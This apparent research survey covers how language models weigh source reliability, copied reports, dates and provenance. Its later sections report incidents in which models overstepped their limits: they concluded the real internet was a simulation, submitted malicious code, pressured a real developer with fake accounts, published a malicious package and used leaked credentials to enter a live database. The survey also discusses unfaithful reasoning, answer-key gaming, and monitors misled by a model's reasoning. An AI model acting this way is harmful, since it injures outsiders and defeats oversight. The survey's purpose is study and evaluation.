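This calculation treats the observed success rates as exact, although eight cases are a small sample. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, which turns 7/8 into 0.8 and leaves 4/8 at 0.5. P(A) is then 0.8 before the swap and 0.2 after it, so the agent should still switch.

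Agreement between sources needs similar care. If a contributor is right 80% of the time, one report for A makes its probability 0.8. A second, independent report from someone equally reliable raises it to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

A report that only repeats the first person's observation leaves the probability at 0.8, because the report would appear whether the observation was right or wrong.

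### Recognising the better source and acting on it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios. (A different team created the benchmark with 12 levels of authority.) In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00. Two sources later disagree about whether it is in the upper or lower cabinet, and the model must choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. One source was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two sources' track records and changed nothing else.

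In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better record. The share of correct answers measures recognition. To measure influence, they compared the model's choices before and after the swap:

Δ = P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

By the standard above, Δ should be 100 percentage points. A model that ignores the records scores zero. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

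| Model | Recognised the better source | Effect of swapping the records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified the source with the better record, but this made no difference to its choices. Failure to identify the better source doesn't explain the low scores, because the effect on Qwen3.5-27B was the same when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which it had identified that source both times. It never identified two equal records as equal, and in a follow-up test it gave both exact counts correctly only 54.5% of the time. But choosing the better source only requires ranking the records, which it did correctly.

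However, a low score is not always a mistake. The trusted record from 10:00 already names one of the two cabinets, and a reader might assume that binders tend to stay where they are. If that reader thought the original cabinet was more than 87.5% likely before seeing the reports, a source that is right 7 times in 8 could not overturn the belief, and swapping the sources' track records would not change the answer. The researchers therefore don't treat any answer to these questions as correct and measure only the change in answers.

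The models also ran under different settings. The researchers turned reasoning off in the open models they hosted themselves and used the providers' settings for the commercial ones. All the models had to return only an answer. The difference in settings may explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol, though GPT-5.4 was also a commercial model and the swap barely affected it.

A model can also give a source's stated track record the wrong amount of weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy *r*. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A hint should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). At 25% accuracy, which is the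 same as guessing, the factor is 1 and the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the hint should make the hinted answer less likely.

Both models moved towards the hinted answer on average even when the predictor's stated accuracy was zero. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use evidence against an answer but did not treat a low accuracy as such evidence. Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of replies per question to estimate these shifts, which limited them to very small models.

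### Independent reports and copies

Zhang and colleagues also built up the evidence for one answer step by step. First, a messenger passed on an original record, and then the same messenger repeated it. Next, a second messenger passed on the same record. Finally, the second messenger passed on an independent record instead. The table shows how much each step changed the models' choices, in percentage points.

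| Change | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same messenger repeats the report | 2.0 | 17.3 | 2.7 | −23.0 |
| A second messenger passes on the same record | 5.7 | 9.7 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| The second messenger has an independent record | 58.7 | 27.0 | 75.0 | 42.3 |

Only the independent record adds evidence, and it had the largest effect on all four models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, although it had almost ignored the sources' track records. Claude Opus 4.7 gave considerable weight to mere repetition, and GPT-6 Sol became less likely to choose an answer after reading the same report twice, which is hard to justify.

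In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, a second copy from the same user influenced the models far more than a second user did. The prompts may explain the difference, since these scenarios state which original record each messenger is passing on, so the models didn't have to work out that two reports had a common origin.

When a model has to pick one answer, its choice may also fail to show that it correctly accounted for the sources' independence. A rise in probability from 0.8 to 0.94 should make the model more confident, but it doesn't change which answer is likelier. In another set of scenarios, two agreeing sources relied on either separate original records or a shared one. This difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on whether both sources had been right in 7 of 8 cases or in 4 of 8. One report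 from a reliable source may already have been enough to decide its answer.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for probabilities. The researchers also covered cases between full independence and copying, as when two people read the same bank statement and each might misread it. They gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, each with a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated all the numbers needed for an exact answer, including the correlation between reports from the same source. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and how many they counted as in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers.

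| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 2.9 |

Haiku counted three copies as almost three separate reports, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. The strongest recent models can therefore do this calculation when a prompt supplies the numbers. When Shao and colleagues replaced most of the numbers with a verbal description of how closely the reports were related, the two models came that close in fewer than half the cases. No model could be expected to match the exact answer without the numbers, which ordinary documents also lack.

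In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy from another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of these claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. When a note explained that all three were reprints of one wire story, phi4 still accepted 82%, and the difference from 90% could be chance.

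Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three reprints, and none when the note accompanied the reprints. Three reprints of one story provide no more evidence than one report, so the note should have returned the rate to about 64%, not lowered it to zero. When the model could also answer "unsure", it chose that answer for 89% of claims with a single report and for all of them with the note. These answers are more consistent.

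### When an event happened and where the text mentions it

If a report describes the binder's location at 08:00, the trusted record from 10:00 supersedes it. If the report describes the location at 12:00, it may show that somebody has moved the binder since the record was made. A model should therefore take the time of the event into account and ignore the order of the paragraphs. These times appear in the scenario's text, so the experiment doesn't test how models treat dates attached to a file.

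GPT-6 Sol behaved almost perfectly. Changing the event's time moved its choices by 99.8 points, while changing the order of the paragraphs moved them by 0.2. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shifts were 52.3 points for time and 43.7 for order, and it favoured whatever came last. InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, responded more to order than to time and favoured whatever came first. If Qwen3.5-27B assumed that binders stay put, that could justify ignoring track records, but it wouldn't justify being sensitive to paragraph order.

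The quality of the current evidence had little effect on any model's choices, which changed by at most about 15 points. In some scenarios, for example, a photograph showed either the object's whole identifying tag or only the first part. Part of a tag may still be enough to identify the object, so it is hard to say how much the choices should have changed.

These differences mostly disappeared when a trusted record gave the answer for 14:00. The stronger models then answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so a test in which one document settles the question would not show how a model weighs disputed evidence.

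### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues next tried to get three Qwen models to use the information they already had. The researchers added text just before the question and again measured the effect of swapping the sources' track records, this time on all 500 scenarios.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
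| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, although it added no new information. Organising the facts by source made little further difference to the use of track records, but adding the rule made a large difference. The rule is advice to consider each source's reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports are independent and when the events occurred. It also includes warnings against counting repeated reports as separate evidence and against letting the order of the text decide the answer, but it doesn't include the answer itself.

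The rule may work partly because models have learned to follow their users, and so give more weight to track records when users tell them to. Similarly, a statement of precedence made the models Barkett tested defer when credentials had little effect. The reason may not matter much to a developer who wants better answers. But even with the rule, the larger models fell well short of 100 points, and the smallest did not respond to track records at all. The rule did make the smallest model more sensitive to independent evidence, which moved its choices by 58.2 points instead of 36.2.

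The effect of text order was easier to correct. Irrelevant text alone reduced it from 41.8 points to 16.0 in Qwen3.5-27B, perhaps because neither account came directly before the question anymore. Restating the facts reduced it to 6.6. However, the rule also lowered that model's sensitivity to event time from 82.3 points to 70.5.

A more specific rule can make good judgment worse. Shao and colleagues instructed models to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this exactly, so they discarded useful evidence whenever a source's reports were not pure copies. When the reports were fully independent, the instruction added 0.044 to the models' average squared error. That is about a third of the 0.133 average error that even exact answers have on these problems, because the evidence leaves the truth uncertain.

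The same instruction helped Haiku, which counts copies too heavily, when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. A developer therefore needs to know how the documents are related and how the model weighs them without such an instruction. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which explained that copies add nothing and that other reports from the same source may add something. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with copies than the first instruction did.

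### Statistics that cannot be right

In those experiments, the prompt states everything that bears on a source's reliability. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect a flaw they have to infer. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number. In one, an analyst puts a company's customer retention at 75%, while a senior partner, a bank and a customer give figures that average 46%. The model reads the chat and gives its own estimate.

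The simplest version of the analyst's message gives only the figure. Another describes a sensible method applied to 2,400 customer accounts, and a third adds a valid 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. A fourth describes the same method but gives an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for so few accounts. The standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should be roughly 3.5 points wide instead of 0.06.

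Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

SPI = (ŷ − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others. An index of 0 means the model follows the others, and 1 means it follows the analyst. When the analyst stood alone, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. In the retention example, an index of 0.67 corresponds to an estimate of about 65%.

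Most of that influence came from the description of the method. Valid statistics added some more, and impossible statistics added roughly 74% as much as valid ones, averaged over six models and three topics. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add nothing, since they are no better than having no statistics. However, an analyst who used technical jargon that didn't fit the task gained hardly any influence.

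The same models could often find the flaws when they read the analyst's message alone and had to review its statistics. They criticised every message in that test, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that identified the specific error. All six models found the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. The errors in the other topics were harder to find. In an advertising experiment, the *p*-value was lower than the design allowed, and in a disease survey, the correlation was higher than such data can produce.

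The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why the topics should be considered separately. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over all patterns of agreement. If the model weighted the sources equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Topic | Found the flaw when reading it alone | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
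|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On customer retention, where the flaw is easiest to see, Opus gave the impossible interval no extra credit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved almost the same way. When Pradhan and Goley asked Opus which source was most credible on this topic, it chose the analyst 94% of the time with no statistics and 52% with the impossible ones, so it discounted the impossible statistics. In the advertising case, Opus could rarely find the flaw, so it credited the statistic more because it lacked the relevant knowledge than because it failed to use knowledge it had.

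The disease survey is the best evidence for the study's main claim. Opus nearly always found the flaw when it reviewed only the message, yet the analyst influenced it more when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they seldom checked the statistics. Opus questioned the correlation in only 1.7% of its reasoning about the disease survey. On customer retention, Sonnet questioned the interval 29.4% of the time, and in about half of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway. Endorsing the analyst may be reasonable, because a study of 2,400 accounts with a badly reported interval may still be better evidence than a partner's impression. Turning reasoning off in four of the models left the overall pattern unchanged.

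### Signals inside the models

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, to find out what the models represented while reading the chats. They trained each probe on one topic and tested it on another, so that it could not rely on a topic's vocabulary. Probes for distinguishing suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes for distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56.

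When the models read the analyst's message alone, probes separated valid from impossible statistics much better, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. The signal for the disease survey pointed the opposite way from the other two, so these averages count a consistently reversed answer as a success. The models therefore had a usable signal for each kind of flaw, but no single signal for impossible statistics in general. In the chat with four sources, even the separate signals were nearly undetectable.

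Pradhan and Goley also tested which parts of the chat affected the estimate. They disrupted Qwen's representation of the analyst's message and then restored it one layer at a time. Restoring the message had nearly the same effect on the estimate whether its statistics were valid or impossible. From this and the probes, they conclude that the models respond to text that sounds like competent analysis, without checking whether its numbers are consistent.

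The probes read the models' activations at the end of the prompt and again after the written reasoning, and the scores for statistics were close to chance at both points. The valid and impossible versions of the disease message differ by only two characters, and if a model has no reason to examine them, its activations might not retain that difference at either point. The near-chance scores are therefore consistent both with a model that never checked the statistics and with one that checked them and suppressed the result. Pradhan and Goley also acknowledge that a signal may persist in a form their probes cannot detect.

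Later training did little to fix the problem in OLMo 3, which has public versions from several training stages. From the first stage of instruction training to the last stage of reinforcement learning, the gap in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on the source preference index, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

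### Prompts for checking statistics

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the system prompt. General advice to think critically had no meaningful effect. Asking models to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered trust in impossible statistics, but also in valid ones. The third addition was a checklist of the kinds of error to look for, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. An ordinary developer could not write this checklist without knowing the errors in advance. The table gives the source preference index before and after adding the checklist.

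| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

The checklist widened the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones in all six models, so Pradhan and Goley's description of the outcome as blanket scepticism is too strong for the table as a whole. Opus and Sonnet did lose a good deal of trust in valid statistics, but GPT-5.4 lost little, and its gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28. In Qwen and OLMo, the checklist also raised trust in the impossible statistics, perhaps because it drew attention to the analyst's numbers.

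### Two explanations and their limits

Both studies found that models can correctly answer a direct question about a source but then make little use of the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the model can identify the better track record but gives it little weight until the prompt restates it or includes a rule for using it. Pradhan and Goley think the models rely on a shortcut, trusting analytical language without checking the numbers.

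This may be because the first task only requires comparing facts stated in the prompt, such as 7 correct reports against 4, while spotting an impossible interval requires a calculation. Restating the facts could help with the comparison but cannot supply a missing calculation. Still, much of the evidence from both tasks fits a simpler explanation, that a model compares or calculates more reliably when a question calls for it. Kariyappa and Suh found something similar with instructions, since Gemma could detect a conflict when asked about it separately and still follow the wrong instruction.

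*The SMeL Test* (2025), an earlier benchmark of media literacy, reports similar results. The models were instructed to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit when they had no reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most almost always repeated the untrustworthy claims. They did much better on another task in the benchmark, which suggests that they recognised differences in quality but had trouble not copying what they read.

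If this account is right, a model might do better by first answering the question about reliability and then using its answer. Neither study tested this. Zhang and colleagues kept the two requests separate so that one could not affect the other, and they supplied the restated facts themselves instead of taking them from the model.

Invented scenarios make these measurements possible because training can't have taught a model where a fictional binder is. But they also exclude the model's prior beliefs about real subjects. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already treat as plausible. A false claim about a fictional binder can't match such an answer, so these tests may understate how easily a model accepts a familiar mistake.

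The scenarios are also simpler than ordinary work. Pradhan and Goley always used four sources, and the lone analyst's figure was far from the others. Zhang and colleagues gave each source eight verified cases. In the invoicing project, nobody will tell the agent that one contributor was right 7 times in 8. The agent would have to search old comments, work out which claims turned out to be true, and decide whether a contributor who was right about tax rates is likely to be right about bank calendars.

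## What models infer from file metadata, dates and traces of their environment

The binder scenarios put a source's track record into words. Much of what an agent reads isn't worded as a claim at all. Usually nobody put a modification date or a security certificate there to persuade the agent, but a model can still draw conclusions from it. How much it should conclude depends on a ratio. If S and R are two explanations, such as a staged project and a real one, a trace *E* favours S by the factor

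P(*E* | S) / P(*E* | R)

A factor of 1 means the trace is equally likely under both explanations, so it isn't evidence for either. For example, the test file in the invoicing project would have the same modification date whether someone edited it or copied it to a new machine.

### Publication dates

Some search systems ask a language model to reorder their first results. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dates affect that order. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of every passage and had the model rank the list again. The passage in first place got 1 January 1926, the next one 1927, and so on to 2025 for the last.

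All seven models ranked passages higher when they had newer dates. The average date in the top ten became newer by 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B on one of two collections) to 4.8 years (LLaMA3-8B on the other). A complete reversal of the list would have made it 90 years newer, so the dates had a limited effect on the overall order. Individual passages sometimes moved much further, by as many as 95 places with GPT-3.5-turbo.

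Fang and colleagues also gave four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the researchers added a 1980 date to the passage a model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other, the models reversed their choice in 9% to 25% of pairs.

In both designs, any disturbance could look like a preference for newer text. The top ten started with the oldest dates in the list, so any reshuffling would have made it newer, and in the pairs any change in the choice would have favored the newer-dated passage. A control with the same date on every passage would have shown how much reshuffling the extra text causes. The best evidence for a real effect is that places 11 to 20 also became newer for every model on both collections, which reshuffling alone would not be expected to produce. The models are all from 2024 or earlier.

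Preferring newer text helps when the question is about a current tax rate but hurts when the best source is old. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor, and that just correcting a typo can reset a page's date while the content stays the same. GPT-6 Sol handled time almost perfectly if a report stated when an event happened, but a publication date alone doesn't indicate whether anything in the text is new.

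### Answers left in metadata

Metadata can also contain the answer to a question the model is asked. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The six kinds of hint included an answer in the question's metadata and a user's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over all six kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

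Using the metadata can be reasonable, since someone who just wants the right answer may be glad of it. But if the explanation omits the hint, the user can't judge whether the hint was trustworthy. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 that used only hints about what the user thinks. It also cites research in which reasoning looked faithful but left out key factors, with large differences between model families.

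More recent models sometimes write such reasons down. When Anthropic scanned the training of Claude Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, it flagged about 2% to 3% of episodes, and 15.5% of those involved guessing what the answer key contained. In one, the model worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected the key to have 6. The scan relied on the model's written reasoning, so it could count only cases where the model stated its reason.

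### Signs that a setting is staged

Traces can lead a model to conclude that its surroundings are fake. In 2026, several models acted on that conclusion against real targets during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a network built for the test. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems. The prompts had stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

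The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a separate incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled some safety filters. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

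The models misread dates, among other things. A model's training ends some time before people use it, so the correct date can seem to be in the future. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model considered whether it was inside a sealed replica of the world with a future date. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in the AISI incident concluded that the year was probably 2026 and that the code-hosting site GitHub was real. The agent still treated the developers as part of the test.

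In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full study of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real and catalogued the bad arguments in its answers. The table shows some of the traces the model cited as signs of a simulation.

| Trace | Share of answers | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a CLAUDE.md file | 90% | The developer uses Claude as a coding assistant |
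| The developer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many developers use them and say so |
| The profile or README invites contributions | 49% | Open projects commonly do |
| The developer merges their own changes within about a minute | 45% | The developer works with AI agents |
| Dates are in 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The researchers consider the CLAUDE.md file equally likely in a real project and a staged one. That may be slightly too strict. Someone staging an attack on coding assistants would nearly always include such a file, while only some real developers have one, so the file could be two or three times as likely in a staged project. But Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub, where almost every project is real, so even a factor of three makes little difference to the probability that this one was staged.

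### When the evidence contradicts the prompt

In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new packages. The model then used credentials leaked by one scanner to enter that company's live database. It described the internet as simulated throughout, and said the scanners were actors in the exercise.

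Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of cases. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt, and a model that has been told it has no internet access should need more evidence to believe otherwise. The change over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that share had fallen close to zero, even though it had seen far more of the real internet.

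Anthropic also changed the evidence and reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to a course of action. With stronger signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. When one line in a tool result explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

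Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in another incident. It recognised that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it went on to access the company's system after Anthropic added various pieces of text. The figures include cases where it only read pages.

| Added text | Runs with any access |
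|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice in the system's output that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, since Opus 4.7 had already accepted that, but permission did matter. The notice arrived as tool output, which has no authority to set the model's task, but a system's owner has the right to decide who may enter it. Opus 4.7 mostly respected that right when someone stated it explicitly, and otherwise almost never asked whether it had permission.

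### Saying that the target is a real person

AISI's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had accurate information about its situation. They returned to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and had the harness summarise the work so far, as it does when a prompt gets too long. They corrected misleading wording in the original summary, such as calling real people "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Software simulated all later tool results, so the model's actions didn't reach anyone.

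With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it about the situation directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its actions during the task contradicted the answers it gave when asked, much as other models identified the source with the better track record and then ignored that record.

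Adding a section that prohibited attacks reduced the number to 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred it.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest.

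### Why the models carried on

This may have happened because the models trusted the prompt too much. The people who wrote it had the authority to set the task, but they were wrong about whether the machine was connected to the internet, which is a matter of fact. A sensible agent would believe them at first and change its mind as evidence accumulated. Suppose their statement makes a simulation 99% likely, and each sign of a real system is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the odds that the internet is real are 3⁵ to 99, a probability of about 71%.

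The signs aren't fully independent, because a good enough replica would produce all of them at once. The internal research model explained them this way, concluding that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. But it should also have weighed how likely it was that anybody had built one.

In both incidents, Mythos 5 favoured the reading that let it continue with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning. Deference to the prompt can't explain the AISI replay, where the attacks continued even though the added text said the developer was real. Mythos 5 also didn't simply give too much weight to small traces, since it treated a CLAUDE.md file as proof of staging but dismissed genuine certificates and working websites.

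Part of AISI's evidence for this is weak. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. But the developer was real, so an honestly mistaken model would also have produced bad arguments mainly for that conclusion. Their finding that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did is more persuasive. Anthropic found another hint of bias. When it told Mythos 5 that operators would not read its answer, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

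Reckless pursuit of the task explains much of the behaviour, even if the model had no settled view about what was real. Anthropic inserted a user message restricting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the message. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where the model continues because it has already been continuing.

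The test environment had shut down the internal research model's assigned target. When Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every run within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command didn't work. These models would probably have done less damage if they had been able to give up.

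The form of the clarifications may also matter, because AISI put them in a summary of the model's own earlier work, which doesn't show who established each fact. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a task would normally come in a system or user message. With Opus 4.7, a prohibition from the operator stopped all access. Still, a model that has read 16 consistent statements that its target is a real person has good reason to check before continuing, whoever wrote them.

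The reruns were simulations, as some models correctly suspected, which makes it hard to apply their attack rates to real systems. This doesn't excuse the original incidents, however. A model's claim that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from actual use. They advise testers to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model has called its surroundings fake.

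### Newer models and the monitors that read their reasoning

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. All three models took these actions only after describing something in their surroundings as fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computer systems were real but called the people bots or actors.

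AISI's version had 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement may reflect better recognition of tests as well as better behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim to know how much each contributed. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

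When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

A model's false conclusion about its setting can also mislead its supervisor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a second model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the claim in the written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor caught the harm only because the model had noted it in its reasoning.

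## When stale, unauthorised or forged records change an agent's actions

An agent can do the wrong thing even when it obeys only its user. To carry out a request, it has to fill in values such as a recipient, an account number or a date, and it takes these from whatever it has read. If a value comes from an old note or another customer's record, the agent does the requested task with the wrong details. Ranking instructions by authority doesn't prevent this error, because the note or record contains no instruction.

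### Authority over a single decision

Suppose a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent's input includes a current result from the company directory, an outdated address from memory, and an outsider's note naming another recipient. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, use this example to explain why they assess authority separately for each decision. The old address doesn't affect whether to send an email, since the agent would use the same tool for any recipient, but it conflicts with the directory result about who the recipient should be.

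They therefore split an action into the choice of tool and the choice of each argument (a value the agent passes to the tool). For each choice, they label a piece of context valid if its source is entitled to settle that choice and its content supports the right answer. They label it invalid if its source is not entitled to settle the choice and its content supports a competing answer. Most other context is neutral, including an outsider's note that happens to contain the right address. Invalid context need not be malicious or even false, since the old address may still be a real address of Alice's.

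These labels are hard to apply, and people seem to disagree quite often about what a source may decide. The study has 450 tasks, each with three choices and eight pieces of context, which makes 10,800 labels. Three outside annotators relabelled 2,400 of them using a written guide. All three agreed on 67.1%, and their consensus matched the researchers' labels on 78.9%.

### Changing only the source label

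In the main experiment, every prompt included a policy that only the user's current request, trusted current records and explicit policies could settle a choice. Liao and colleagues added one sentence to all the valid and neutral context, labelling it as coming from a trusted current source in one version and an untrusted external source in the other. In one task, where the right tool exchanges an item for a customer, the added sentence either supported this choice by saying the customer wants an exchange or competed with it by saying to cancel the order instead. The task, the sentence and its position stayed the same in both versions, so any difference in results must come from the label.

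They measured how strongly a model supported the right answer *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, with the score

*v* = Σ [log *q*ₜ − log(1 − *q*ₜ)]

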